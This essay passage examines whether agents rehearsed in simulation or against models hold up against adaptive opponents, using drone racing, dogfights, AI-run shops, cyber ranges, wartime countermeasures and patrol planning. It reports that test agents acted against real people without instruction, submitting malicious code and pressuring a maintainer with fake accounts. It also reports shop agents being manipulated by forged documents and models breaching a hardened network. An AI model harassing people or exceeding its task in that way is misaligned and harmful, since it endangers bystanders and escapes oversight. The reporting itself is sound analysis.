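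Models also differ in how they play, so anyone who rehearses against a single model is partly rehearsing against its style. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) recounts a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas with nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile ones, and Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. Newer models showed similar styles in simulated nuclear crises.

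Another skill is working out what a particular opponent is like from their past moves. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) tested this by asking people and language models to infer wargame players' attitudes to risk and reward and their likely preferences. Experts scored about 86 out of 100 and ordinary participants 78, while the best of three language models, DeepSeek R1, scored 49. These models are also old, so the gap may have changed.

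### Training a model on ten million choices

A model can do better if its developers train it to predict people. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) collected data from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices. They described each experiment in ordinary language and trained Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict what each person did next. They published the final version of the paper in Nature as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

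Centaur was tested on participants whose data had not been used to train it. The table converts the results into the probability that each model typically gave to the choice a person actually made.

| Model | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 64% |
| Specialised psychological models | 57% |
| Llama before the extra training | 56% |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, and it still predicted well when a task changed modestly. It had trained on gambling tasks with two options. On a related task with three, it gave the choice people actually made a typical probability of 66%, compared with 38% for a specialised model. On logical reasoning questions, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training, the figure was 19%, up from 15% before the extra training. The training therefore helped even there, though these two figures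 aren't comparable with the gambling ones because they depend on how many answers a question allows.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts well but raises theoretical concerns about treating it as a model of how the mind works. Good predictions are enough for rehearsing a plan when the situation resembles the model's training data. When it doesn't, the mechanism matters, because a model that has learned only surface patterns is more likely to fail.

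### Does understanding of opponents come with scale?

Noam Brown used to think that a program playing against others needed an explicit model of each of them, because people have motives and are less predictable than the rest of the environment. Cicero, which he helped to build, works this way. In 2025 he told Latent Space that he had changed his mind. He now thinks that as models become more capable, they learn on their own to understand other agents, including that those agents have goals, and that designers don't need to build this in.

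Centaur offers some support for this. Its extra training added parameters equal to only 0.15% of the original model, so much of its ability must already have been present in Llama. Smaller models trained on the same data did well less consistently on new kinds of experiment. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) also supports this. It compared how models and people judged unfamiliar games, for example by estimating the likely payoff. The judgements of advanced reasoning models were closer to people's than those of other models, though differences remained on individual games.

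Brown claims only that capable models understand the agents they deal with. A model may understand people well and still imitate them badly, especially if its developers have trained it to give the best answer instead of a typical one. So the Taiwan wargame results don't necessarily contradict Brown, even though the more capable models matched the experts on fewer actions.

A stronger objection is that high average accuracy can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose the rival supermarket makes 100 decisions in a year, matching a competitor's price in 99 of them and buying the dairy in the other. A model that always predicts a matching price is right 99% of the time, but it is useless for rehearsal because it misses the purchase. The participants in Centaur's experiments also had nothing to gain from surprising a model, whereas a rival can gain from being unpredictable.

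Cicero is a partial answer to this objection because it did well against opponents who lied to it and tried to win. But the game was familiar and had a fixed list of moves, and Cicero had more than a hundred thousand earlier games to learn from. None of these studies tested how well a model predicts motivated opponents in a situation new to both sides.

Researchers could test this by writing a new negotiation game after the models have finished training and letting players propose moves that the rules don't list, with a referee to decide what happens. Half the players would receive a fixed fee. The others would earn more for beating the program and have a week to study it. Models of different sizes would predict each important decision in advance, and the researchers would keep the predictions sealed because people may change their behaviour if they learn what was predicted. If Brown is right,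 larger models should predict both groups better, including when players invent moves. If the objection is right, larger models should improve mainly at predicting the players with a fixed fee.

Accuracy alone wouldn't settle the matter, because some opponents are unpredictable on purpose. Even a perfect model of the minimax attacker in the two-target game could do no better than predict "B" every time and be right three times in four. The researchers would also need to let some programs rehearse against simulated opponents, give others no rehearsal, and compare how much they earned against real people.

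## How have agents trained in simulation done against live opponents?

Some programs that practised in simulation have since competed against people in drone races, dogfights and table tennis matches. Most of their simulators were approximate, because nobody can compute exactly how air flows around a propeller or how a ball leaves a rubber-covered bat. Most of the programs therefore had to cope with the difference between simulation and reality as well as an opponent.

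### Drone racing

Drone-racing pilots steer small quadcopters through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that raced three human champions.

Swift learned alone in a simulator rather than by self-play, with rewards for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view. A policy trained only this way flies badly on a real drone, because the simulator models the drone's motion slightly inaccurately and treats its position as always known. To correct for this, the researchers flew the drone around the real track while a motion-capture system recorded its exact position. They measured how reality differed from the simulation, added these differences to the simulator, and trained the policy further.

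The track had seven gates and a lap of 75 metres, and the first drone to complete three laps won. Both sides flew drones of the same weight, shape and power. The human pilots had a week to practise on the track.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, two-time international cup winner | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

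The drone Swift won 15 of 25 races against champion pilots and set the fastest time by half a second. A drone exactly as good as the pilots would win at least 15 of 25 about 21% of the time, so the races show that Swift reached their level but not that it was better. The totals also don't show whether the pilots improved from race to race.

Of Swift's ten losses, four came from colliding with a gate, four from colliding with its opponent, and only two from flying more slowly than the human. Swift had no information about the other drone and always flew for the fastest expected time, whereas a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash. Human pilots could also carry on after a crash if the drone still worked, which Swift had not been trained to do. A change in lighting could make it fail. Swift did react faster, in 40 milliseconds compared with about 220 for expert pilots.

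Guido de Croon, a drone researcher at Delft University of Technology, said that wind, changing light, less clearly defined gates and other drones still posed sizeable challenges, according to Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*. His university's team won the next major contest, in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, with a drone that used a single camera and a neural network trained in simulation. The team's paper, *MonoRace* (2026), describes an indoor track with 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. The organisers banned external positioning systems, so teams couldn't use motion capture to correct their simulators at the venue.

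The Delft drone flew two laps in 17 seconds, according to UAS Vision's *Artificial Intelligence Triumphs in World’s Most Sophisticated Autonomous Drone Race*. heise online's *Autonomous drone beats human drone world champion in race* reported that it also won the knockout races between humans and AI, beating three former champions of the Drone Champions League. But it finished third in a race between four autonomous drones, despite flying more than twice as fast as the slowest. *MonoRace* attributes the third-place finish to the drone's inability to avoid collisions.

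In the January 2026 rematch, Minchan Kim, a world champion from South Korea, beat a drone built by another team, TII Racing, in a best-of-nine final. The score was 4–4 and Kim was leading the last race when the drone clipped a gate and failed to recover, according to DroneDJ (2026). The drone had flown the championship's fastest autonomous lap, 12.032 seconds, as the news agency Bernama reported, so speed probably wasn't its main problem. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* describes Kim as knowing the course by heart and waiting for the drone to make a mistake.

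The two championships show that simulation-trained drones can compete with the best pilots without help from sensors outside the drone. The 5–4 score is only weak evidence that human instinct still matters, which is how DroneDJ interpreted the result. It is equally weak evidence that humans had learned to beat the machines since 2025, because another team had built the drone.

*On Your Own* (2025) describes another racing drone, which outperformed professional pilots in an arena where its designers could tune it using exact position data. Where they couldn't, it was only competitive with a champion, so this kind of tuning may still matter.

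### Air combat

In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighter jets against each other. The winner, a program by the company Heron Systems, had trained through reinforcement learning. It then won 5–0 against an experienced F-16 pilot who wore a virtual-reality headset.

The contest took place in a simulator, so the program didn't face any difference between practice and reality. It was given the other aircraft's exact position, and both sides had only guns. It was also very good at head-on gun attacks, which safety rules forbid pilots to practise in real aircraft. The pilot changed tactics for the last fight and survived longer, but still lost. Five fights by one pilot are too few to show whether more practice would have closed the gap.

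DARPA and the US Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. Over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, at distances down to about 600 metres. Safety pilots on board the X-62A didn't have to take over. DARPA didn't disclose who won, so these flights show that a learned policy can fly safely close to another fighter, but not how well it fights.

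In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested an AI agent in a Gripen E fighter. In the last of three flights, it practised long-range combat against a crewed Gripen D. This kind of combat depends more on sensors and on guessing what the other side knows than on tight turns. The public accounts don't include a win-loss record comparable with the 5–0 result from the simulator.

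All of these opponents followed agreed rules, which kept them from doing things an enemy could do, such as bringing an unannounced second aircraft or using a weapon that the exercise didn't include.

### Robot table tennis

In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024), D'Ambrosio and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a robot arm against 29 people it had never played before. The robot had separately trained skills, such as a topspin forehand, and a higher-level program that chose among them.

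The researchers first recorded how balls moved when people played. They trained the robot in simulation on these shots, had it play against people, added the new shots to the collection, and trained it again. If a person hits a kind of shot that the simulation lacks, the robot may lose the point, but it can practice against that shot in the next round of training.

The robot won 13 of its 29 matches. It beat every beginner and 55% of the intermediate players, but lost to all the advanced ones. The matches followed standard rules, except that the human always served because the robot couldn't.

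Both sides could adapt during a match. The robot recorded which skills worked against its current opponent and used that record to choose among them. Stronger players noticed that it struggled with backspin, partly because it had trouble returning low balls without hitting the table. Backspin is legal and common, so the players had found a weakness against a familiar move, not a new kind of move. The robot played each person only briefly, so the matches don't show how well someone could do after a month of practice against it.

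HITTER, a later paper from 2025, reports that a humanoid robot sustained a table tennis rally of 106 consecutive shots with a person. This is impressive control of a walking robot, but a rally that long requires both players to keep the ball in play, and an opponent would try to end it.

### Running a shop

The rules of a sport restrict what the other side can do, but a shop's customers have many more options. Two experiments with a vending machine allow a rough comparison between simulated and real customers.

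Backlund and Petersson (2025) of the company Andon Labs created *Vending-Bench*, in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate the machine, orders stock by email and sets prices. A formula determines how many items customers buy, based on factors such as price, day of the week and weather. The simulation tests the model but doesn't train it. The model was trained beforehand, mainly on text.

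Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, averaged a final net worth of about $2,200 over five runs. A person finished with $844 in a single attempt at the same task. The results varied widely, and even strong models sometimes misread a delivery date and never recovered. The simulated customers couldn't bargain, so the models never lost money to a persuasive customer.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payments. Customers could send the model messages, and Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves.

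The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Employees talked the model into giving them discount codes, and it let some of them reduce their prices after the sale. When one person asked for a tungsten cube, others did too, and the model sold the cubes below cost. It also made mistakes unrelated to manipulation, such as passing up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

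In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company changed several things at once:

- It replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5.
- It added better tools for tracking stock, costs and customers.
- It required the model to check prices and delivery times before making an offer.
- It added a second AI agent as chief executive.

The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks in which it sold goods at a loss became rare. Anthropic thought the required checks had helped a great deal, but was less impressed with the chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% after the chief executive arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

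The agents remained easy to mislead in unfamiliar situations. One was ready to agree on a price for onions to be delivered in the future until somebody pointed out that US law bans onion futures. Another offered a security job at less than the minimum wage.

The Wall Street Journal then tried a similar machine in its newsroom. Its reporters persuaded the agent to give away nearly everything, including a games console, and the business ended up more than $1,000 in debt. After an AI chief executive tried to restore order, a reporter convinced the agents with forged board documents that appeared to suspend the executive's authority, a tactic unavailable to the simulated customers in Vending-Bench.

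In November 2025, Andon Labs made its simulation harsher with Vending-Bench 2, in which some suppliers overcharge or mislead the model and deliveries can fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still turned $500 into about $3,800 over a simulated year. Because the designers had anticipated these problems, practising with them is more like learning additional known tactics than facing a reporter who invents a new one.

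The real customers were also unusual, because many of Anthropic's employees and the Journal's reporters wanted to see what they could make the agent do. The trials therefore probably exaggerate how much an ordinary shop would lose. They are more informative about contests such as a price war, where an opponent has a strong reason to look for weaknesses. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

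### Computer networks without a defender

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attack and defence. The range described here, like the vending machine, was used to test language models, not to train them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a range called Zero Energy that follows many good security practices. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, it had no deliberate weakness for models to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models still gained control in every completed run.

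| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The institute had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

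The models succeeded by finding routes the network's designers hadn't planned. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. A setup error also gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. So an incomplete list of moves can help an AI, unlike in the newsroom, where people surprised the agent.

Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team and no human or AI response to incidents. It was also small, had no real users, and lacked the cloud services that most organisations rely on. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards. The result is strong evidence that the models can break into a well-protected network when nobody is fighting back, but little evidence of how they would do against live defenders.

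Hiding from defenders may be harder for the models than finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's average success in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was 100%, up from Sol's 85%, but its evasion score was 52%, compared with Sol's 51%.

### Adding AI defenders

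Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran the same AI attacker with and without an AI defender. The attacker and defender both used Claude Opus 4.6. On two practice networks, the attacker had an hour to collect "flags", markers placed on the target machines. On two larger and more realistic networks, the researchers counted how many machines the attacker took over.

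| Network | Without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 if every machine was defended, 4 if only one was |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 if every machine was defended, 18 to 21 if only one was |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines in about 4 hours | 6 of 13 in about 12 hours |
| Military exercise | All machines in about 48 hours | None in about 7 hours |

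Defending every machine made a large difference on the practice networks. On the 30-machine network, however, the defenders achieved this by making every server unreachable, which would also shut out legitimate users.

On the company network, the fall from 11 captured machines to 6 may be partly due to chance. The attacker had also taken only six in an earlier undefended attempt, partly because some workstations crashed. The defended attack did take about three times as long. When a smaller model defended the network instead, the attacker took 11 machines in under five hours, almost as if there were no defender.

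In the military exercise, the attacker facing no defender needed several sessions to succeed and took only three machines in the first four hours. The seven-hour defended run, in which the attacker took none, is therefore more fairly compared with those three machines than with the eventual complete victory. The attacker also failed against the smaller model, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute this mainly to security measures already in place.

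On the two larger networks, the defenders also started 30 minutes early, with a full description of the network and its passwords. Most conditions had only one or a few runs. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the smaller model. The trials suggest that an active defender can make a large difference, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how large.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested whether defence still has an advantage when the services must keep running. In 23 live contests between AI agents, defenders repaired their systems 54% of the time, while attackers gained initial access 28% of the time. When a defence counted as successful only if the service also stayed available, the defenders' rate fell to 24%, and the difference from the attackers' rate was no longer statistically significant.

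### People on the other side

At the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in April 2026, security professionals attacked networks defended by ten student teams and one team made up entirely of AI agents. The AI team finished seventh of 11, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). It had up to 32 agents working with little human help, while each student team had eight members.

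The human attackers also used AI agents. They found the agents fast but unreliable, and supervised them closely. One agent installed malicious software on its own operator's computer to find out what the software did.

In an earlier competition of the same kind, Claude placed 10th of 28 teams. Anthropic cautioned that the attackers had targeted Claude less aggressively than they had the human teams. A defender's score depends partly on how hard the attackers try, and a static test can't measure that effect.

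None of these competitions measured how much human defenders would reduce an AI attacker's success, because nobody ran the same attack with and without them. An accidental encounter in July 2026 does show how a few people responded. Agents in an AISI test acted against real people on the internet without being instructed to. A software maintainer reviewing one agent's proposed change noticed that the code was malicious and rejected it. The agent then used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, without success. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no harm.

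These people responded well the first time they encountered the agent, with no chance to study it beforehand. But AISI's *Incident Report* warns that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

### Comparing the contests

| Contest | Fixed physics | Fixed rules | Opponents could learn | Unlisted moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone racing | Yes, imperfectly simulated | Yes | Yes, from practice and earlier races | Few |
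| AlphaDogfight | Yes, exactly simulated | Yes | A little, over five fights | None |
| Robot table tennis | Yes, imperfectly simulated | Yes | A little, within a match | Few, mainly unfamiliar shots |
| Project Vend | Yes, but unimportant | No | Yes, over weeks | Many, by customers |
| Zero Energy | Not relevant | Yes | No active opponent | Many, by the AI |
| Networks with AI defenders | Not relevant | Mostly | Yes, during the attack | Some, by both sides |

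The physical contests suggest that an imperfect simulator can prepare a program for a skilled human opponent if its designers can correct the simulator with real data and the rules leave the opponent few ways to interfere. Real data helps because physics, unlike an opponent, doesn't adapt to being measured. After Kaufmann and colleagues recorded how their drone really flew, the air still affected it in the same way.

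The results from the shops suggest that success against simulated people carries over less well when real people can invent new tactics. This evidence is weaker, because the simulated and real shops differed in many ways besides the customers, and the models have since improved. Zero Energy shows that a capable model can itself find moves that are missing from the list, so AI does not always do badly when the list is incomplete. The model's advantage then depends on whether anyone on the other side notices those moves in time.

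These findings come from very few cases. Swift raced three people, Heron's program fought one, and the robot arm played 29 people. The evidence on misleading customers comes from a few related shops, and the two realistic networks with AI defenders had one run for each defending model. None of the human opponents had nearly as much access to the agents they faced as KataGo's attackers had.

A better test would put the same agent against the same people twice, first limiting the people to a fixed list of moves and then letting them make any legal move. The people would need a reward for winning and several weeks of repeated play. If the agent's results fell only in the second version, the likely cause would be moves missing from its training. If its results fell equally in both, the people would have learned how to beat it.

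## How quickly do human defenders adapt?

In war, unlike in most of these trials, people have the motive, time and freedom to look for weaknesses. How quickly a new weapon becomes ineffective therefore roughly measures how much a simulator of the war would have to predict.

### Shells that stopped hitting

Excalibur is an American GPS-guided artillery shell. Ukrainian crews fired thousands of them between December 2022 and August 2023. *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (Patt, 2024), testimony to the US Congress by a researcher at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, reports that about 70% hit their targets at first. Six weeks later only 6% did, because Russian forces had adapted their electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to jam or mislead an enemy's equipment. The shell hadn't changed, so a simulator with perfect ballistics but no model of the Russian adaptation would have predicted the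 initial hit rate correctly and overestimated the later one by a factor of nearly twelve.

The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments that describe the same problem in many American satellite-guided weapons. Ukraine stopped using some of them. Hit rates for other weapons are hard to find, so Excalibur may be an extreme case. *Jamming JDAM*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, notes that no exact figures are public for Ukraine's guided bombs, though leaked US documents showed concern about jamming.

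Patt also told Congress that a new weapon in Ukraine performs at its peak for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. Units that can reprogram their own drones achieve about 50% "efficiency", compared with barely 20% for units that wait for a company to do it. He credits these figures to Jack Watling of RUSI. They are rough, and Patt chose them to argue for faster military software. Units with their own programmers may also be better in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

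### Drones on a cable

Small drones and the defences against them have been through several rounds of adaptation. Pilots steer FPV (first-person view) drones by live video, originally over a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Jammers have no effect on a fibre-optic cable, and Russia was the first to guide these drones through one, according to *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025). Ukraine then found it harder to protect its supply routes near the front. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, judges that the change has severely limited electronic warfare against drones.

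A simulator built for radio drones and jammers might have covered frequencies, transmitter power and flying height but not control by cable, even though wire-guided weapons were already old. Its designers could have known every component of the new drone and still not have combined them.

New designs also spread quickly. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) reports that each side can copy the other's hardware within weeks, using captured drones and battlefield footage, although both encrypt their software. *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) reports that Ukrainian development cycles have shrunk from years to weeks or even days.

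Russia copied methods as well as machines. Ukraine's small, semi-autonomous drone units were very effective while Russia had no advanced drone operation of its own. Russia then studied those units and built up an elite unit, Rubikon. In RUSI's *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine’s drone warriors* (2025), the analyst Bob Tollast says Ukraine now needs a more centralised plan in response.

A countermeasure doesn't always defeat a plan. Defense.info puts Russian interception rates at 85–90% against most types of drone, but says Ukraine has still achieved strategic effects. If 90% of drones are intercepted, an attacker who sends 100 still gets ten through, which may be enough if drones are cheap. A simulator that missed the countermeasure would underestimate the plan's cost by a factor of ten, but might still correctly predict that the plan could work.

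### The games before Midway

Armed forces often rehearse with wargames, in which people play both sides and umpires decide the results, sometimes with dice. A human opponent can try moves that no programmer listed, but the umpires decide whether those moves count.

In May 1942 Japanese commanders spent four days on the battleship Yamato rehearsing their attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. The player commanding the American side sent bombers from the atoll against the Japanese aircraft carriers. The dice gave nine hits, enough to sink the carriers Akagi and Kaga. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the game, cut the hits to three, which saved the Akagi. The Kaga sank but reappeared in a later game. In the real battle a month later, American aircraft destroyed both ships and a third carrier on the first day.

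The historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully call the game "four days of scripted silliness". But the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) defends Ugaki's ruling, noting that the bombers in the game attacked from high altitude and that such bombers could rarely hit a moving ship. The battle supported his ruling. *Was the Battle of Midway Won or Lost?* (Wirtz, 2026) lists seven American air strikes that reached the Japanese forces. In one, 17 B-17s from Midway attacked two carriers from high altitude and missed. Dive bombers from American carriers did the damage in the seventh.

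Ugaki's staff seem to have made a worse mistake elsewhere in the game. According to Rubel's *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was raiding Midway, which is roughly what happened in June. The planners apparently ignored the question because their plan depended on surprise and they had no time to write another. Rubel argues that they should at least have sent more search aircraft in the direction of a possible ambush. In the US Naval History and Heritage Command's account, *H-006-1*, the opposing player carried out the ambush and the umpire ruled it "impossible".

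No records of the game survive. The story of Ugaki's ruling comes from a single participant, the pilot Mitsuo Fuchida, who wrote about it years later and got other important facts about the battle wrong. Rubel relies on Fuchida's book, so his account doesn't independently confirm the story.

If the story is true, it was reasonable for Ugaki to correct an unlikely dice roll, but not reasonable to ignore the ambush. A game played once over four days can't average out luck the way self-play programs can over millions of games. Ignoring the ambush, however, removed a move that the enemy really had.

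### Millennium Challenge 2002

Sixty years later, the US military spent $250 million on Millennium Challenge, an exercise that combined computer simulation with live forces and involved 13,500 personnel. US Joint Forces Command ran it to test new ways of organising a rapid campaign. The scenario was set in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the opposing "red" force, which resembled Iran's or Iraq's.

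Zenko (2015) gives the fullest account in *Millennium Challenge*. The American "blue" side sent an ultimatum ending in a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack and struck first. He launched missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, and he sent speedboats full of explosives. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five to ten minutes.

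The controllers refloated the ships. They later forbade Van Riper to shoot at the aircraft bringing in blue troops, told him to place his air defences in the open, and refused to let him use chemical weapons. In his report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), he complained that the rules for night fighting changed three times in three days. One version let blue, but not red, start combat at night. From 29 July, the exercise director sent orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. After that, Van Riper wrote, blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive enemy" in him. The Pentagon released the report in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) requested it.

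General Buck Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, defended the exercise in a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said it was an experiment with methods of command, not a contest. The transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so the live troops couldn't wait for simulated chemicals to clear. The navy would normally fight from beyond the horizon, but the real ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved the virtual fleet there too. The operators had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because they kept firing at civilian traffic.

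Van Riper's report partly addresses the last point. The simulation had wrongly made air-launched missiles impossible to shoot down, but when a naval expert excluded all their hits, blue's losses fell by only one ship. This doesn't correct for the fleet's position. Rubel also points out that players tend to take more risks than they would with real lives at stake. The 19 sinkings are therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a real fleet, but better evidence that blue's staff hadn't prepared for an enemy who attacked first.

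Kernan was also right that an exercise can test some things even when its ending is fixed. For example, the blue commander really did keep in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders from an aircraft in flight. But the exercise couldn't show that the new methods would defeat an enemy who was free to respond. Joint Forces Command conceded in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that the controllers had eventually constrained the red side until the outcome "was scripted".

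The restart did no harm, since self-play programs restart all the time. Blue then applied what it had learned and fended off red's later attacks. But the controllers also took away some of red's moves after the restart, so nobody could tell how much of blue's improvement came from learning.

### Patrols that the enemy can watch

Guards face a similar problem from the other side. Their plan is a patrol schedule, which the people they hope to catch can study. Security games model this as a leader-follower contest, also called a Stackelberg game. The defender leads by committing to a probability of guarding each target. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching, but not where the guards will be on a given day, and then chooses a target. The defender looks for the probabilities that give the defender the best result after the attacker chooses.

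In the two-target game, this gives the familiar answer of guarding A, the richer target, three quarters of the time. Real defenders and attackers may value targets differently, so the game may not be zero-sum and the best commitment may differ from the minimax policy.

ARMOR has used this model since 2007 to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. Nobody knows how well it works, according to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), because researchers can't run a controlled experiment with real terrorists. Years without an attack would prove little, because attacks on airports are rare. Researchers ran field experiments with a later system, TRUSTS, which also planned patrols against fare dodgers, according to the same paper.

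In the simplest leader-follower model, the attacker always finds the best response. People misjudge probabilities and make mistakes, so researchers replaced this assumption with models fitted to human choices. In one common model, quantal response, the attacker chooses each target with probability proportional to exp(β · u), where u is the attacker's expected gain from that target and β measures how reliably the attacker picks the better option. The attacker chooses at random when β is zero and almost always chooses the best target when β is very large. Researchers estimate β from people's past choices.

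If β = 1 in the two-target game, the defender should now guard A about 88% of the time, because the attacker will still choose A fairly often even though B offers more.

| Defender guards A | Average loss if β = 1 | Loss if the attacker always chooses best |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 88% of the time | 0.69 | 0.88 |

The fitted model improves the defender's result by 0.06 if it is right, but worsens it by 0.13 if the attacker is cleverer than expected. In laboratory experiments with people, models of imperfect attackers improved the defenders' results. Researchers are still looking for ways to limit the damage when the model is wrong. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) treats such protection as a kind of insurance.

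### Looking for snares

Poaching is a better test than terrorism because it happens often and leaves evidence. PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, predicts where poachers will strike and plans patrols for park rangers. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020) reports that the first version ignored hills and other terrain when planning routes. The developers later added a detailed route planner.

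*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that divides a park into one-kilometre squares and time into three-month periods. For each square, the system uses features such as rivers, roads, villages and animal density. It also uses how much rangers patrolled there in the previous period, so that it can learn whether patrols drive poachers away. It trains on three years of records and predicts poaching in the next year.

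The records are poor. In some, rangers found no sign of poaching in 99.6% of cases, but they may have missed well-hidden snares. Xu and colleagues therefore had the model estimate the uncertainty of its predictions and used those estimates to plan patrols. Using historical data, they calculated that this would increase the number of snares found by an average of 30%.

The field evidence improved with each test. In the first, rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park spent a month in areas that the model picked out, but the test had no control group, so the result was inconclusive. Next, rangers spent eight months visiting 27 areas that the model rated as high or low risk, according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020). This test was more convincing, although only 9% of the areas counted as high risk. Xu and colleagues then ran larger tests in another Ugandan park and in Cambodia's Srepok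 Wildlife Sanctuary, rating areas as high, medium or low risk. They report that the predictions held up at both sites. In Srepok, where 72 rangers cover 4,300 square kilometres, patrols removed more than 1,000 snares in one month.

That number alone doesn't show how many snares the rangers would have found on their usual routes. It is also easier to show that the model can find snares, which is what the tests measured, than to show that poaching fell or that poachers failed to adjust over several years. Even so, PAWS is the best evidence here that a formal model can help against people who adapt, as long as it keeps receiving new data.

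Poachers attack often, which gives defenders plenty to learn from, and they mostly keep choosing where to put snares in a park whose map hardly changes, so an update every three months may be enough. In Ukraine, where a new weapon stays at peak effectiveness for about two weeks, six rounds of countermeasures could pass between updates.

### Why a response can take years

Defenders can respond only after they notice a problem, understand its cause, agree on what to do and find the means to do it. A gun crew whose shells start to miss may at first blame its own aim. The software maintainer who rejected an AI agent's malicious code did all of this alone, but a large organisation has to pass the problem between people who may disagree. US Navy wargames in the 1920s and 1930s repeatedly suggested that a fleet sailing straight from Hawaii to relieve the Philippines would need island bases on the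 way. According to Rubel, supporters of the direct route still prevailed until the mid-1930s.

Electronic warfare is a recent example of a threat that defenders understood but didn't fully answer. In 2011 the US congressman Rick Larsen warned that it was among the fastest-moving threats, while the equipment the Pentagon was buying would last for decades. He said electronic warfare was "the first thing we cut" in peacetime, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Excalibur later failed in Ukraine. In 2025 Dan Caine, the nominee to lead the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that the military's skills in electronic warfare had withered over 20 years and that several American systems still lacked adequate protection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Caine*.

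People seeking money for electronic warfare have a reason to stress the gaps, and the United States had not ignored the subject entirely. Its jamming aircraft flew more than 700 missions around Libya in 2011. But for two decades it mostly fought enemies who couldn't jam its weapons, so neglecting the problem did little harm. Updating equipment slows the response further. Patt notes that a new version of the F-35 fighter's core software can take years, whereas radios in Ukraine need reprogramming or replacing after about three months.

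### Finishing before the response

Let T be the time from the moment an opponent can first detect a plan until the plan achieves its aim. Let R be the opponent's response time, counted from the same moment:

R = time to notice + time to understand + time to agree + time to act

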